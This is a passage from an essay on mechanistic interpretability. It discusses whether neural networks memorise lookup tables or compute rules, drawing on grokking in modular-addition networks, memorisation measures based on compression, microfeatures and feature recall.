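and gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest when c is the correct sum. The network used five values of k, which help to separate the correct answer from its rivals. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

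Each intermediate quantity in this network applies to all pairs and helps to determine the answer, which the argument about pure memorisation rules out. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency (one of the five values of k). Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made it perform much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the network's switch from the table to the calculation mainly to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the calculation requires smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Lack of space does not explain the switch. The table takes only about 87,000 bits, which would easily fit in the network's more than 200,000 weights at 2 bits per weight.

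To see when the network switched from memorising to calculating, the researchers removed the five frequencies from its output at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was not yet relying on those frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss without the frequencies rose, while the ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs stayed flat. The network was increasingly calculating answers it had previously memorised. Its performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

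Beckmann and Queloz describe this change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. But for thousands of epochs the network contained both a table and a calculation, so describing it as only one of them would have been incomplete.

It is less clear why training finds this particular calculation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that experiments on a trained network can identify the parts it needs without explaining why training produced them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features come to dominate because they start with favourable random values.

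### When a table turns out to be temporary

Even in these networks, researchers long treated the MLP as a black box, knowing its inputs and outputs but not how it turned one into the other. An earlier study of a related type of network had described the layer by running it on every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call this a "null interpretation" in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, because it provides no understanding of how the layer works.

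One study of networks that add modulo 59 found a pattern in the neurons' weights. Each neuron reads one wave and writes another, and the shift of the second is almost exactly twice the shift of the first. This pattern lets us treat the sum over neurons as an approximate integral, in which each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Up to a constant factor, the integral equals cos(k(a + b − c)), the quantity needed to score the answers.

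Yip and colleagues measure how well they understand the layer by how much computation it takes to check its behaviour. Checking n inputs one by one takes about n × N × d operations for a layer with N neurons and d dimensions. They aimed for about N × d + n. With 3,481 pairs, 512 neurons and, say, 128 dimensions, this would reduce the work from about 228 million operations to 69,000. Their interpretation let them meaningfully bound the layer's error without running it on every pair. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the same standard to other small models, using interpretations to derive proofs shorter than one that checks every input.

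The layer had always worked this way, but a table was the best description anyone had until someone noticed the pattern. Pythia's lookup could also follow a pattern that nobody has noticed. But Yip and colleagues knew that the network's inputs and outputs were sines and cosines, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a comparable clue about how athletes' names should relate to their sports.

### Three tests

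The easiest way to check for a rule is to measure accuracy on new examples. A table cannot be the whole explanation if the network does better on them than the base rates allow, and if it does no better, it has probably not learned a general rule. But the grokking experiment shows that a network can start calculating answers well before this test detects it. At epoch 9,000, the network still did badly on new pairs, even though it was already calculating many of its answers to the training pairs.

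Compression gives a more precise measure. Morris and colleagues compare the model under study with a reference model that approximates the general pattern of the data. If p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to a text x, their estimate of how much of x the model has memorised comes to

log₂(max(p_model, p_ref) / p_ref)

The result is zero unless the model assigns the text a higher probability than the reference does. The question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" shows why a reference matters. The answer has 31 digits, so it takes about 103 bits to specify for someone who cannot calculate it. If the reference can calculate it, the answer does not count as memorised, even if the question was in the model's training data.

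Measuring memorisation against a reference model creates a problem for facts about the world. For ordinary text, the reference is a larger model trained on much more data. It also encodes the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, so the measure would count almost none of that fact as memorised. The measure can separate what is peculiar to one training set from what is widely known, but this does not establish whether a network uses a lookup table or a rule.

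Artificial languages avoid this problem because researchers know the exact rules. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), each string still carries 20.93 bits of information for a model that knows the grammar perfectly. If a model needs fewer bits to encode a string from its training data, it must have memorised something about that string.

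The most demanding test of a description is whether it predicts what happens when a researcher changes the network. A sum of lookup tables describes the neurons only as they behave in the intact network. If we switch off a neuron in an early layer, later neurons receive inputs that are not in their tables, so we can't use the tables to predict their outputs. A description of the mechanism should predict the result. In the modular addition network, for example, the account based on angles correctly predicts which frequencies the network needs. If researchers still have to run the altered network to find out what a change does, their description does not yet improve on the table.

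### Do single examples count as features?

One way to resist the argument is to count microfeatures as features. Henighan and colleagues do this when they describe overfitting as storing data points, instead of general features, in superposition. On this view, the intermediate states of a memorising network have meaning because each combines features for individual examples.

Whether it helps to describe neurons using features for individual athletes, such as "is Michael Jordan", depends on how the network uses those features. If the network has a separate direction for Michael Jordan and retrieves his sport, team and country from it, then "is Michael Jordan" explains something common to all three facts. But if each neuron responds to hundreds of athletes in arbitrary amounts, a description with hundreds of terms is the neuron's lookup table in a different notation.

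Researchers also disagree about whether "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. The Google DeepMind team use it as their standard example of one. Lawrence Chan, who also worked on the modular addition studies, calls it a macrofeature in his comment on the study by Nanda and colleagues, and expects that a sufficiently wide sparse autoencoder would find it. Both can be right, depending on what counts as an example. Jordan is a single row in a table of athletes, but he appears in many passages of a language model's training text, and recognising him helps to predict the next word in all of them. The feature generalises across texts about Jordan but not from Jordan to other athletes.

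Canary strings are a clearer case of pure memorisation. People insert these unique strings into documents so that they can later tell whether a model was trained on those documents. Chan notes that language models can often reproduce some canary strings, and doubts that a sparse autoencoder would have anything to find, since the strings have no internal structure.

### Recalling features and combining them

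Beckmann (2026) argues in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that neural networks recall features, which gives another way to describe a lookup. A "Michael Jordan" feature can trigger "plays basketball" because the weights store that association, although nothing in the input contains it. This adds recall to the usual view that networks combine simple features into more complex ones, as when an image classifier combines edges into a circle.

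In the tidy network from the first section, the step from "Michael" and "Jordan" to a neuron for the man is feature combination, and the step from that neuron to basketball is feature recall. Feature recall can also happen in a network that generalises. In Beckmann's example, an image classifier that has detected a circle could recall the digits that usually contain one (0, 6, 8 and 9).

The difficulty is that both descriptions apply to any matrix. If x_i is the activity of input feature i and w_ik is the weight from it to output feature k, the output is

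y_k = Σ_i w_ik x_i

We can read this as checking how well the inputs match a pattern of weights, or as each input adding its stored weights to the output. The arithmetic is identical. Beckmann accepts that the distinction may be only a matter of interpretation, but he also proposes a way to measure it, the connectivity ratio:

CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

A ratio near 1 means a single input accounts for most of the weight leading to feature k, which would suggest recall. A low ratio means many inputs contribute, which would suggest combination. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.9, while four equal weights give 0.25.

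This measure seems to get the standard case wrong. Suppose 400 of the athletes in the tidy network play basketball. The basketball feature then has 400 equal incoming weights, one per player, and a ratio of 1/400. The formula would classify this as combination, although the network is just looking up each player's sport. Beckmann also mentions a variant that scales each weight by the input's activity on a particular prompt. This would fix the problem, because when the prompt is about Michael Jordan, only his neuron is active and the ratio is 1.

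No one has tried either version on a trained model, and both require researchers to identify the features first. Beckmann suggests using transcoders for this, but if a transcoder had one latent per athlete, the ratio would indicate recall regardless of how the underlying neurons produce the answer.

### Does it matter if some lookups stay opaque?

Chan responds to the athlete study by hoping that no interesting cognition depends heavily on memorisation that nobody can interpret. Researchers might never learn how a model looks up the facts behind a dangerous capability, or even what all those facts are, but they could still recognise the circuits that use them. This fits the Google DeepMind team's advice to treat the early layers as a black box and study their outputs.

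Some evidence supports this hope. In the Dallas example, researchers could follow and change the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin without knowing how the model stores either fact. The results on arithmetic are less encouraging, because they suggest that models may memorise some of the calculations they use in reasoning. Even then, a researcher who could read the input numbers and the result could check the calculation without understanding the lookup.

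The hope is harder to defend if the aim is to rule out unexpected behaviour. A memorised response to one unusual input need not share a macrofeature with anything else the model does, so researchers might not discover it unless they happened to test that input. Yip and colleagues raise the related concern that MLPs nobody has managed to compress leave many parameters unexplained, which makes it harder to detect anomalies or guarantee how a model will behave.
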